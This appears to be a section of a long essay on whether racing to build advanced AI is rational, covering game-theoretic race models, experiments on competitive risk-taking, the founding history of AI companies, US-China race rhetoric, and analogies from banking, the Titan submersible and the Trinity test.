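A leader who doesn't know which column applies should abstain if there is more than a 4% chance that the rival will hold back. A 4% chance of avoiding a 20% risk cuts the total risk by 0.8 percentage points. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, this reduction is worth 0.8, exactly what the leader gains by going first. Abstaining is the better choice if it cuts the total risk by more than 0.8 points for any reason.

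The size of the catastrophe now matters again. If it counts as a loss of 1,000, abstaining is better once doing so cuts the total risk by 0.08 points. So a person who greatly fears extinction can justify taking part by saying that someone else will build it anyway only if taking part adds almost no risk.

The more rivals a leader has, the easier it is to believe that at least one will go ahead. If five rivals each independently have a 50% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 1 in 32, or about 3%, which isn't quite enough to justify abstaining.

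Abstaining can cut the risk even when a rival is certain to deploy. Tan assumes that more research time makes AI safer, but compares going first with going second as if both happened at the same moment. A rival who is behind will deploy later, after more safety research. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and the rival can use that research, a rival five months behind will deploy at a risk below 19.2%. If research removes 50% a year, a delay of just over three weeks is enough.

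These thresholds are so low because extinction in this example is 100 times as bad as winning is good. The leader in the earlier examples valued winning at 2 and somebody else's success at 1, and counted death as a loss of only 9. At a 20% risk, this leader should abstain only if abstaining would cut the total risk by more than 8 percentage points while a rival carried on, or if there was more than an 80% chance that nobody else would build the technology. The argument for racing is therefore much stronger for people who badly want to win, or who don't regard death as such a large loss.

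The belief that a rival's victory would be worse can justify racing even when the leader's participation adds more than a negligible risk. Suppose a rival's success in Tan's example counts as a loss of 10 instead of 0. Abstaining is then worthwhile only if it cuts the total risk by nearly 10 percentage points. If a rival's success is a loss of 20, the leader should prefer a 20% risk of extinction to letting the rival win with a perfectly safe system. Someone who thinks a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be a fifth as bad as extinction might accept that risk.

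It is harder to accept about a competitor in the same country. If Altman stopped, Anthropic or Google would probably benefit first, and few people think a victory for either would be close to a fifth as bad as extinction. To use the argument about dictatorship, he would have to show that stopping OpenAI would help an authoritarian state overtake all the other American companies too.

### Models in which restraint is stable

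Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

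(½ − x) × (A − B) > c

and each country then accelerates whatever the other does. If c is larger, neither country wants to accelerate as long as the other doesn't.

Suppose that winning is worth 1, coming second is worth 0, and x is 30%. The left side is then 0.2. If accelerating adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that costs 100, c is 1. One country's payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
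|---|---|---|
| Keep to the normal pace | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Accelerate | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The right-hand column shows Tan's cancellation effect. If the rival accelerates, both countries bear the cost regardless, so accelerating is better by 0.2 however large the cost is. If the rival keeps to the normal pace, the cost does affect the choice, and accelerating is worse by 0.8. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable, but both countries prefer mutual restraint.

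Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race, when the players can still choose to cooperate. Tan argues that once a race has begun, each side should take the other's acceleration as given. The disagreement is about how today's rivals would behave, which the mathematics can't settle.

Several others question whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, the game Häggström compares race logic to. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same. They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth a race between countries, that same power means the race risks a great-power war, a loss of control and the end of liberal democracy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding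 existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Countries can then restrain each other by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats. This threat works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. Each country must also be able to detect cheating.

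### Could one country gain by pausing alone?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and finds conditions in which a state should pause even if its rival doesn't. Two states choose whether to race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause, at no risk. The harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which the states know fairly well what building superintelligence would require.

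| Stable outcome | Evenly matched states | One state has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Cost below 1.6 | Cost below 1.0 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leading state pauses and the other races | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

A leading state has room to be careful, while the state behind is tempted to catch up by neglecting safety. Both are more willing to pause when winning gains them less over losing. If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, evenly matched states will both pause once the cost exceeds 5.9, instead of 8.9.

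If catastrophe counts as a loss of 9, as in many of the earlier examples, evenly matched states have just enough reason to pause even without trusting each other. But someone who counted only expected years of life, as in Bostrom's simplest model, would put the loss at about 0.03 and choose to race.

However, a state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model doesn't fully stop developing AI, because it can still win. Against an equally strong rival that races, it safely wins 18% of the time. Pausing alone therefore cuts the total risk from 15% to 12.3%, so the risk of catastrophe doesn't cancel out of the choice between racing and pausing. If pausing meant giving up entirely, the racing state would always win, the risk would stay at 15%, and neither state would have a selfish reason to pause alone. The result is better evidence for developing AI more carefully than for abandoning it.

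Roussel and colleagues believe that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, but they accept that competition still dominates. Greater fear helps only if governments act on it, and a government that fears its rival's AI more than its own may respond by racing harder.

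### Which assumptions matter?

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens when one player holds back.

| Model | If one player holds back | Effect of a worse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | It is less likely to win, but safer if it does | Usually more caution |
| Tan | The rival deploys at the same risk | None, unless one player thinks it is safer |
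| Abraham and colleagues | The danger falls only if the rival also holds back | Mutual restraint becomes stable |
| Roussel and colleagues | It may still win, and safely | Mutual restraint becomes stable, and eventually pausing alone makes sense |

Tan's assumption is the most favourable to the argument for racing. It may hold in the last days before a deployment, when a rival has a finished system and nothing a leader does will stop its launch. It is less likely to hold years earlier, when a leader is deciding whether to found a company or how quickly to train the next model, and rivals have time to respond.

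### Is AI a winner-takes-all race?

Tan also assumes that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others militarily and economically, leaving them almost nothing. Nobody knows whether this is true, but believing it can change what people do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in AGI policy exercises run by the research organisation RAND, participants who saw a large first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive government response.

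AI companies have so far been able to survive coming second. Anthropic and xAI both started years after OpenAI and still reached the frontier. Abraham and colleagues add that a country that is behind might even gain by learning from the leader's work. But a system that could rapidly improve itself might turn a short lead into a permanent one, so the companies' history is only weak evidence about a race to superintelligence.

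A smaller prize for winning weakens the case for racing but doesn't eliminate it. In Tan's example, if the player who comes second gets a quarter of the prize, going first is better by 0.4 instead of 0.8. Abstaining is then worthwhile if it cuts the total risk by more than 0.4 points.

### Would rivals carry on regardless?

Real companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms that care only about profit. Each firm can develop AI at any speed up to 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed g. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's.

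The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which they measure as a rate of disaster:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that and (1 − g) × α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace.
- Above (1 − g) × α, a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer stable.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, both firms would do better at a safe pace, but a firm that slowed down against a rival determined to race would only lose its lead. If each expects the other to race, both will race, and each will feel that its expectation was correct.

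Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues find that more information increases the danger. The results differ because teams in that model choose their safety level only once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Firms that can respond to each other also need information to catch cheating.

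Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A rule on research that applied to all three labs would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit.

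The figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the racing labs behave as that scenario assumes. How rivals respond also depends on how the prize works, and they may not slow down. But the model shows that rivals can partly copy restraint, in which case stopping alone would help, though much less than a common rule. There is little experimental evidence yet on how people respond to the risk of shared ruin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, players faced only private risks.

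If race logic keeps leaders going, they should want an agreement that would stop everyone. In Tan's example, such an agreement would be worth 19.2 to a leader about to deploy, many times the value of the prize. The leader with a loss of 9 and a private prize would gain only 0.2, because an agreement would also deprive that leader of AI's benefits. Several leaders have said they would slow down if others did. Leaders who most fear extinction should be willing to give up far more for an agreement than those who mainly want to win.

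## Does competition itself make people take more risk?

In the formal race models, how much each player wants to win is fixed. But people may want to win more once they see a choice as a contest. A leader who takes a risk only because of what rivals are likely to do would stop if every rival reliably stopped too, while one who has come to care about winning for its own sake might be disappointed if the race ended.

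An auction in a class for executives shows both motives. *Auctions and Auction Fever* (Ku, 2000) describes the sale of a $20 bill in which the two highest bidders both had to pay, but only the highest got the money. Once two students had bid $19 and $20, it made some sense for the first to bid $21, because stopping meant losing $19 and winning at $21 meant losing only $1. But they carried on to $2,000. By then the bids were rising by $50, so each student had to add $100 to their own last bid to get back in front. The winner lost $1,980, which was $80 more than they would have lost by stopping at their previous bid of $1,900, so the last bid made no financial sense. The loser recalled being "more concerned with 'winning' and 'not giving up.'"

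### Caring about the gap

Between 1959 and 1962, the psychologists Alvin Scodel, Sayer Minas and colleagues noticed this motive in simple two-player games played for points or small sums of money. In one game, cooperating was the best choice for each player whatever the other did. Many players still chose the option that lowered their own score but lowered the other player's more. In 1967, David Messick and Warren Thorngate studied the same behaviour as "relative gain maximisation", in which a player tries to widen the gap between the two scores and not simply to raise their own.

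A leader who cared only about the gap between themselves and a rival would accept almost any risk of extinction for a chance to finish ahead. Extinction would kill them both, which would leave the gap at zero.

Nobody is likely to be that extreme, but a milder version also matters. In the earlier examples, success was worth 2 units to the leader and 1 to anyone else, death was a loss of 9, and the leader broke even at a risk of about 18%. Suppose the leader also gets w units of satisfaction from each unit by which they beat the rival. The break-even risk becomes

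(2 + w) / (11 + w)

which is 20% if w is 0.25 and 25% if w is 1. The leader's fear of death and estimate of the danger are the same throughout.

### A laboratory race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes the closest thing to an experiment on AI leaders' situation. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online to play two companies racing to develop a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 participants.

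In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if they had chosen it in every round.

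The table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, worked out from these rules.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher levels of risk, both players do much better if they both stay safe. But a player can beat a rival who never makes an unsafe move by making just one, so each is tempted to do so even when the maximum risk is 90%.

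Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between six coin-flip gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't. In a 10% group that they added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so people did respond slightly to the danger.

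Players responded more to each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one (a coefficient of 0.607). A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a safe move would therefore choose it about 65% of the time after an unsafe one. This result comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers designed after seeing that their predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had planned, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference could have been due to chance.

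The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

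A player who cared only about money might copy a rival's unsafe move, just as one who hated losing might. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies in a model of the game, and at a maximum risk of 90% the best was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused.

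The setback in the game affected only the winner, so a careful loser kept their earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would destroy careful companies along with reckless ones. Few people would treat the risk of losing a £2 prize like the risk of dying. A more informative experiment would let one player's unsafe moves wipe out both players' earnings, and would compare these players with people who faced the same danger alone.

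### Athletes and fund managers

In experiments on tournaments, where pay depends on rank, people generally take more risk when their chance of winning is low or when the winner gets most of the prize. Much of this is sensible, because someone who is sure to lose by playing safe, and gets nothing for coming second, has nothing to lose by gambling.

The risk professionals take in a competition can depend on their rank. In 2012 Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero studied weightlifting competitions, where athletes must announce each weight before attempting it, so researchers can measure the risk they choose separately from how well they lift. Athletes just behind the leaders took more risk than either the leaders or those far behind. Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks reported in 1996 that investment fund managers who were behind at mid-year tended to make their funds riskier in the second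 half. But when Jeffrey Busse repeated the analysis in 2001 with daily instead of monthly returns, the effect disappeared.

The argument that a trailing competitor has nothing to lose doesn't apply to a trailing AI company, because its leader would be risking their own life. A trailing athlete risks a failed lift, and a trailing fund manager mostly risks other people's money.

Rivalry can also affect people who aren't behind. Christopher To and colleagues found in 2018 that American football teams were more likely to attempt risky plays against their traditional rivals than against other opponents. The rules and points are the same in both kinds of game, so the difference seems to come more from a change in what people want than from a change in rewards. But beating a rival may also bring a coach real rewards, such as a safer job.

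### Near the top, with few rivals

Garcia and Tor's *Rankings, standards, and competition* builds on experiments in which people ranked second and third were less willing to accept a profitable deal with a rival than people ranked 202nd and 203rd. Garcia and Tor add that people became competitive when the rival was about to overtake them in the ranking, and that doing worse than the rival on a single task wasn't enough to cause this.

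Garcia and Tor reported in 2009 that students finished an easy quiz faster when they thought they were competing with 10 people than with 100. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, extra competitors usually add to the danger. Both could be true, since a crowded race gives each company more reason to cut corners while making the contest feel less personal. Frontier AI has only a few leading companies, which know each other well and follow public rankings of their models, so their rivalry should be particularly strong. However, Garcia and Tor measured how competitive people were, not how much danger they would accept.

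### Auction fever

Ku also describes how Chicago auctioned the decorated fibreglass cows from a street exhibition in 1999. Auctioneers expected the cows in the live auction to fetch about $4,100 each, but the average price was $32,300. Cows sold online went for nearly six times their estimates. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan examined the bidding and found that people were most likely to exceed the limits they had set for themselves near the end, when only a few bidders remained.

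Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*, attribute such behaviour to excitement. In their model, rivalry and time pressure raise people's arousal, which makes them think less carefully. Adam, Krämer and Müller (2015), in *Auction Fever!*, studied this process in two laboratory experiments and measured bidders' physical arousal directly instead of relying on what they reported.

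The cow prices are weak evidence of irrationality, because the money went to charity, so some buyers may have been generous, and nobody had much experience of pricing fibreglass cows. Some economists doubt that auction fever exists. McCarter and Winn (2019), in *The Rational Irrationality of Auction Fever*, accept that it exists but find that it becomes less likely as the financial stakes rise, whether in sales of Amazon gift cards, eBay auctions or the laboratory. If this pattern extended to life-and-death decisions, auction fever should hardly affect technology leaders.

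But the effect of the excitement depends on how much a leader personally loses by giving in to it. In the earlier example of marginal risk, going ahead added one percentage point to the total danger, a loss to the leader of only 0.1 units. A leader who thinks this way loses little by indulging a wish to win, even though the stakes for humanity are as high as they could be.

AI development lasts years rather than minutes like an auction, so leaders have plenty of time to calm down. Individual launches are more hurried. OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week. When the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the industry in January 2025, Altman wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring forward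 some releases. He seems to have enjoyed the contest, and DeepSeek's success changed OpenAI's schedule. But the releases may have been harmless, so this doesn't show that he accepted a greater risk of catastrophe.

### How distrust created the AI companies

Several of the leading AI companies exist partly because their founders distrusted someone else. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how others reacted. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. In 2016 Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad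 news if DeepMind won.

The founders soon distrusted one another as well. In September 2017, while negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship, and that OpenAI therefore shouldn't adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead. In the same email they asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk left the board in February 2018, shortly after telling the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google.

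Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the next year. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes their departure to alarm at the pace of OpenAI's progress. Amodei has described it more positively, saying he chose to pursue his own vision with people he trusted instead of arguing with someone else's. Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

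Within 13 years, the number of companies that worried people had grown from one to four. Each new founder could argue that AI would be safer in their hands, but their company also became another rival for the others to fear.

The emails are better evidence than interviews because people wrote them privately, years before the lawsuit. They aren't neutral, though, because each side in the case chose emails that helped it, and in 2015 Altman was writing to a rich man known to worry about Google. Two years later, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete with it. Transformer reports that one official came to see this as a sales pitch. On both occasions Altman named a rival that his listeners already feared and presented his own project as the answer,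 though he may also have believed what he said.

It is hard to tell from the emails whether the founders wanted to win for its own sake. When Musk complained that OpenAI was falling behind Google, he might have been worried about his standing, or he might have thought that a company nobody noticed couldn't make AI safer. A choice between winning and safety would reveal more, and OpenAI's board came close to one in November 2023. In an October 2025 deposition for the lawsuit, Sutskever testified that soon after the board dismissed Altman, its members discussed merging with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run the combined company. He opposed the idea but said that other members were more supportive. The merger would have removed a competitor from the race, but it didn't happen, and Altman returned within days.

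The courts haven't settled whose distrust was justified. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim against OpenAI and Altman over the company's move away from its original non-profit form (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Four weeks later a judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). These legal losses don't show that Musk's fears about OpenAI or Google were unfounded.

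### Can talk of a race start one?

If people race because they expect their rivals to, persuading them that a race is under way may be enough to start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that a race, or even just talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between countries more likely.

In the earlier example based on Tan's model, a small change in belief would be enough to make both leaders go ahead. Each leader there should hold back if there is more than a 4% chance that the rival will do the same. Suppose both put that chance at 10%, so both hold back. If speeches and newspaper advertisements then persuade each of them that it is only 3%, both will go ahead, and each will see the other's decision as proof that the warnings were right.

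Experiments suggest that merely giving a situation a competitive label can make people cooperate less. In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported that about two-thirds of people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma called the Community Game, but only about one-third did when it was called the Wall Street Game, although the payoffs were identical. In 2012 Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested why such labels matter. People again cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference vanished when one player moved after seeing what the other had done, and so no longer had to guess. The label had apparently changed what people expected of each other more than what they wanted.

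If the same is true of AI, race rhetoric works mainly through race logic, by making leaders more pessimistic about their rivals. That would be fairly good news, because reliable information about rivals could correct undue pessimism, although it would not make a leader who simply wanted to win more cautious.

### Is China racing?

American companies and politicians often present AI as a race with China. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI war". Transformer notes that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the government's AI plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

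Chinese policy doesn't closely match this picture. According to Transformer, China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government hasn't pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also concludes that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

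Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. There is a little evidence that this has begun. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. The complaint illustrates how the story could fulfil itself, but it is one person's account, and the Transformer article that reports it is based largely on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for the claim. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports similar warnings in a collection of essays from Cambridge University.

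The idea of an arms race also affects domestic law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies in both countries use the idea to resist regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead.

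### A real rivalry under a misleading name

One objection is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of talented researchers and China announcing that it aims to lead the world in AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government can also change its mind faster than its rivals can catch up, so an American official might reasonably prepare for a race that China hasn't yet joined. And if better words could end the competition, leaders who openly fear the race would probably have used them to end it already.

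This reply is much stronger for companies than for countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Funding figures support this view, since the Chinese company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. A leader at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI who expects the other three to carry on is probably right, and that expectation doesn't depend on claims about China.

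However, the rivalry among the four companies and the rivalry with China call for different remedies. American law could slow all four companies at once, without a treaty, and none would lose ground to the others. The main objection to such a law is that China would overtake them. The less China is racing, the weaker that objection is, and the weaker an American leader's claim that nobody could stop the race.

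## Has sharing the danger restrained decision-makers in other fields?

An AI leader who expects rivals to carry on may see little point in stopping, but would still die if the technology killed everyone. Many people assume that sharing the danger in this way makes a leader careful. That assumption can be tested against the records of bankers, submersible builders, physicists and biologists, who have all taken risks that fell partly on themselves.

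### Bank chiefs before 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is the easiest case to measure, because every bank chief executive could lose money but some had far more to lose than others. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 large American banks with full data on their chief executives. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in their bank worth $35.6 million. The median ratio of these holdings to annual pay was about eight.

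Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks whose chief executives had more at stake came through the financial crisis better, as they should have if a personal stake made people careful. They measured each executive's stake by how much he or she would gain from a 1% rise in the bank's share price. When this stake was one standard deviation larger, the bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 were about 9.6 percentage points lower, allowing for the bank's size and earlier performance. The percentage of the bank that the executive owned had no clear relationship with share returns.

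More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported selling none of their shares, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no transactions that protected a chief executive against a fall in the share price. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million, about half of what they had been worth, and the median loss was $5.1 million. People who saw the crash coming would have sold. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chief executives probably took risks they expected to benefit their shareholders and themselves.

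Large stakes may not have caused the poor results. Years of successful risky lending would have made a chief executive's shares more valuable by 2006, and the bank would still have held the risky loans.

Owning shares in a bank can also encourage managers to gamble when the bank has borrowed heavily. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) argue that share-based pay stops motivating managers properly as a bank's equity approaches zero. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and debts of $98 million, so its owners have $2 million. A gamble has an even chance of gaining $6 million or losing $10 million. The gamble loses $2 million on average, but it leaves the owners with either $8 million or nothing, an average of $4 million, because the lenders bear the rest of the loss. Owners with $20 million in the bank would refuse the gamble, since it would leave them with either $26 million or $10 million, an average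 of $18 million.

AI leaders, by contrast, can't pass the loss of their own lives on to a lender.

### Had the bankers already taken their money out?

James Cayne of Bear Stearns and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held the two largest stakes among these chief executives. Both banks collapsed in 2008, and each man's shares lost over $900 million from their peak value. Some commentators concluded that pay couldn't have encouraged the two banks' recklessness.

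*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) added up what the top five executives at each bank had taken out since 2000, in 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the executives' holdings in 2000 | About $800 million | About $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |

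The executives came out well ahead, while shareholders who held their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't foresee the collapse, because otherwise they would have sold everything. They argue that people who can cash in on short-term results every year have a reason to accept a greater chance of disaster at an unknown later date.

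The two studies are compatible. A banker could honestly misjudge a risk and also have little reason to examine it closely.

An AI fortune would be useless after human extinction, whereas cash withdrawn before a crash is still worth something afterwards. But AI leaders receive pay, fame and influence in the meantime, and someone who expects the danger to arrive in ten years can enjoy these benefits until then.

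The larger weakness of the comparison is that losing a fortune is less serious than dying, so people may take risks with their wealth that they would never take with their lives. Even after his losses, Cayne received $61 million for his remaining shares.

### The Titan submersible

Stockton Rush, who co-founded and ran OceanGate, did risk his life by piloting its submersible Titan, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. He also lent the company money. On 18 June 2023 Titan's carbon-fibre hull imploded more than 3,300 metres down, killing Rush and the four other people aboard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the disaster preventable and describes years of warnings.

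| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | The director of marine operations listed 26 components that needed attention | OceanGate fired him five days later, and sued him after he complained to a regulator |
| March 2018 | More than 20 submersible professionals backed a letter saying that the company's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe | Rush saw a draft and phoned to complain |
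| April 2019 | A submersible owner on a test dive heard noises like gunshots and suspected a flaw in the hull | Rush planned more dives to gather data |
| Spring 2019 | The director of engineering refused to approve a Titanic expedition | Rush scheduled more tests, then fired him after an inspection found a large crack |
| July 2022 | People aboard heard a loud bang from the replacement hull | OceanGate kept diving and sent home a contractor who had raised concerns |

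Rush seems to have trusted the vessel. In December 2018 he took the first hull down to 3,939 metres alone. He often said that its sensor system would give ample warning if the hull began to fail. But an engineer who had worked on the project testified that the system could help show between dives whether the hull was wearing out, but was not designed to predict a sudden collapse. After the bang in 2022, the sensors recorded a clear change in the hull, and OceanGate missed, misunderstood or ignored it.

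The U.S. Coast Guard blames the decision to keep diving mainly on financial pressure, operational demands and overconfidence in Titan's design. It would have recommended that federal prosecutors consider a criminal case if Rush had survived. In a second official investigation, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the NTSB also faults the company's engineering process.

Risking his own life didn't make Rush heed the warnings. But pilots of other submersibles risk their lives too, and commercial submersibles had a strong safety record, which the Coast Guard attributes partly to established safety protocols. OceanGate operated outside those protocols, and Rush was in effect chief executive, safety officer and main pilot at once.

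Whether anybody could overrule Rush mattered a great deal. In 2019 the director of engineering's refusal delayed the expedition long enough for a pilot to find the crack. In 2023 Rush left that post empty, so nobody with the same authority could object.

Unlike Rush, who told customers and regulators that Titan was extremely safe, Amodei and Musk have publicly admitted that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. The Titan case is more relevant to a leader who accepts that AI is dangerous but puts too much trust in one safeguard, such as a monitoring system that nobody has tested against a real emergency.

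A single disaster also can't show how often people ignore dangers to themselves. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list other inventors who came to harm. Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental rocket engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead that he insisted was safe. These examples prove that people sometimes ignore such dangers, but they can't show how often either, because Yudkowsky and Soares selected inventors who had come to harm.

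Suppose 1,000 inventors test their own dangerous machines. Of these, 950 are careful and each have a 0.1% chance of dying, while 50 are reckless and each have a 20% chance. About 11 will die, and ten of those will be reckless. Someone who read only about the deaths would think most inventors were reckless, when 95% were careful.

### The Trinity test

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb faced a possible disaster as large as the one AI leaders describe, and they would have suffered it too. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Air hot enough to react would radiate energy away faster than the reactions could supply it, so the process would die out. The scientists exploded the first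 bomb in July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin argued in a report that a runaway reaction was unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". Häggström cites this as a sign that the project went ahead with some doubt remaining. He compares it with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its GPT-4 model. OpenAI judged that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources, and released it even though the company also called for more research.

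The comparison is slightly unfair to the physicists. Their report dates from August 1946, so its final sentence had not been written in July 1945. By the time of the report, five atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the air, and it also covers much larger bombs. But Häggström is right that the people in charge went ahead without experimental proof that the calculations were correct.

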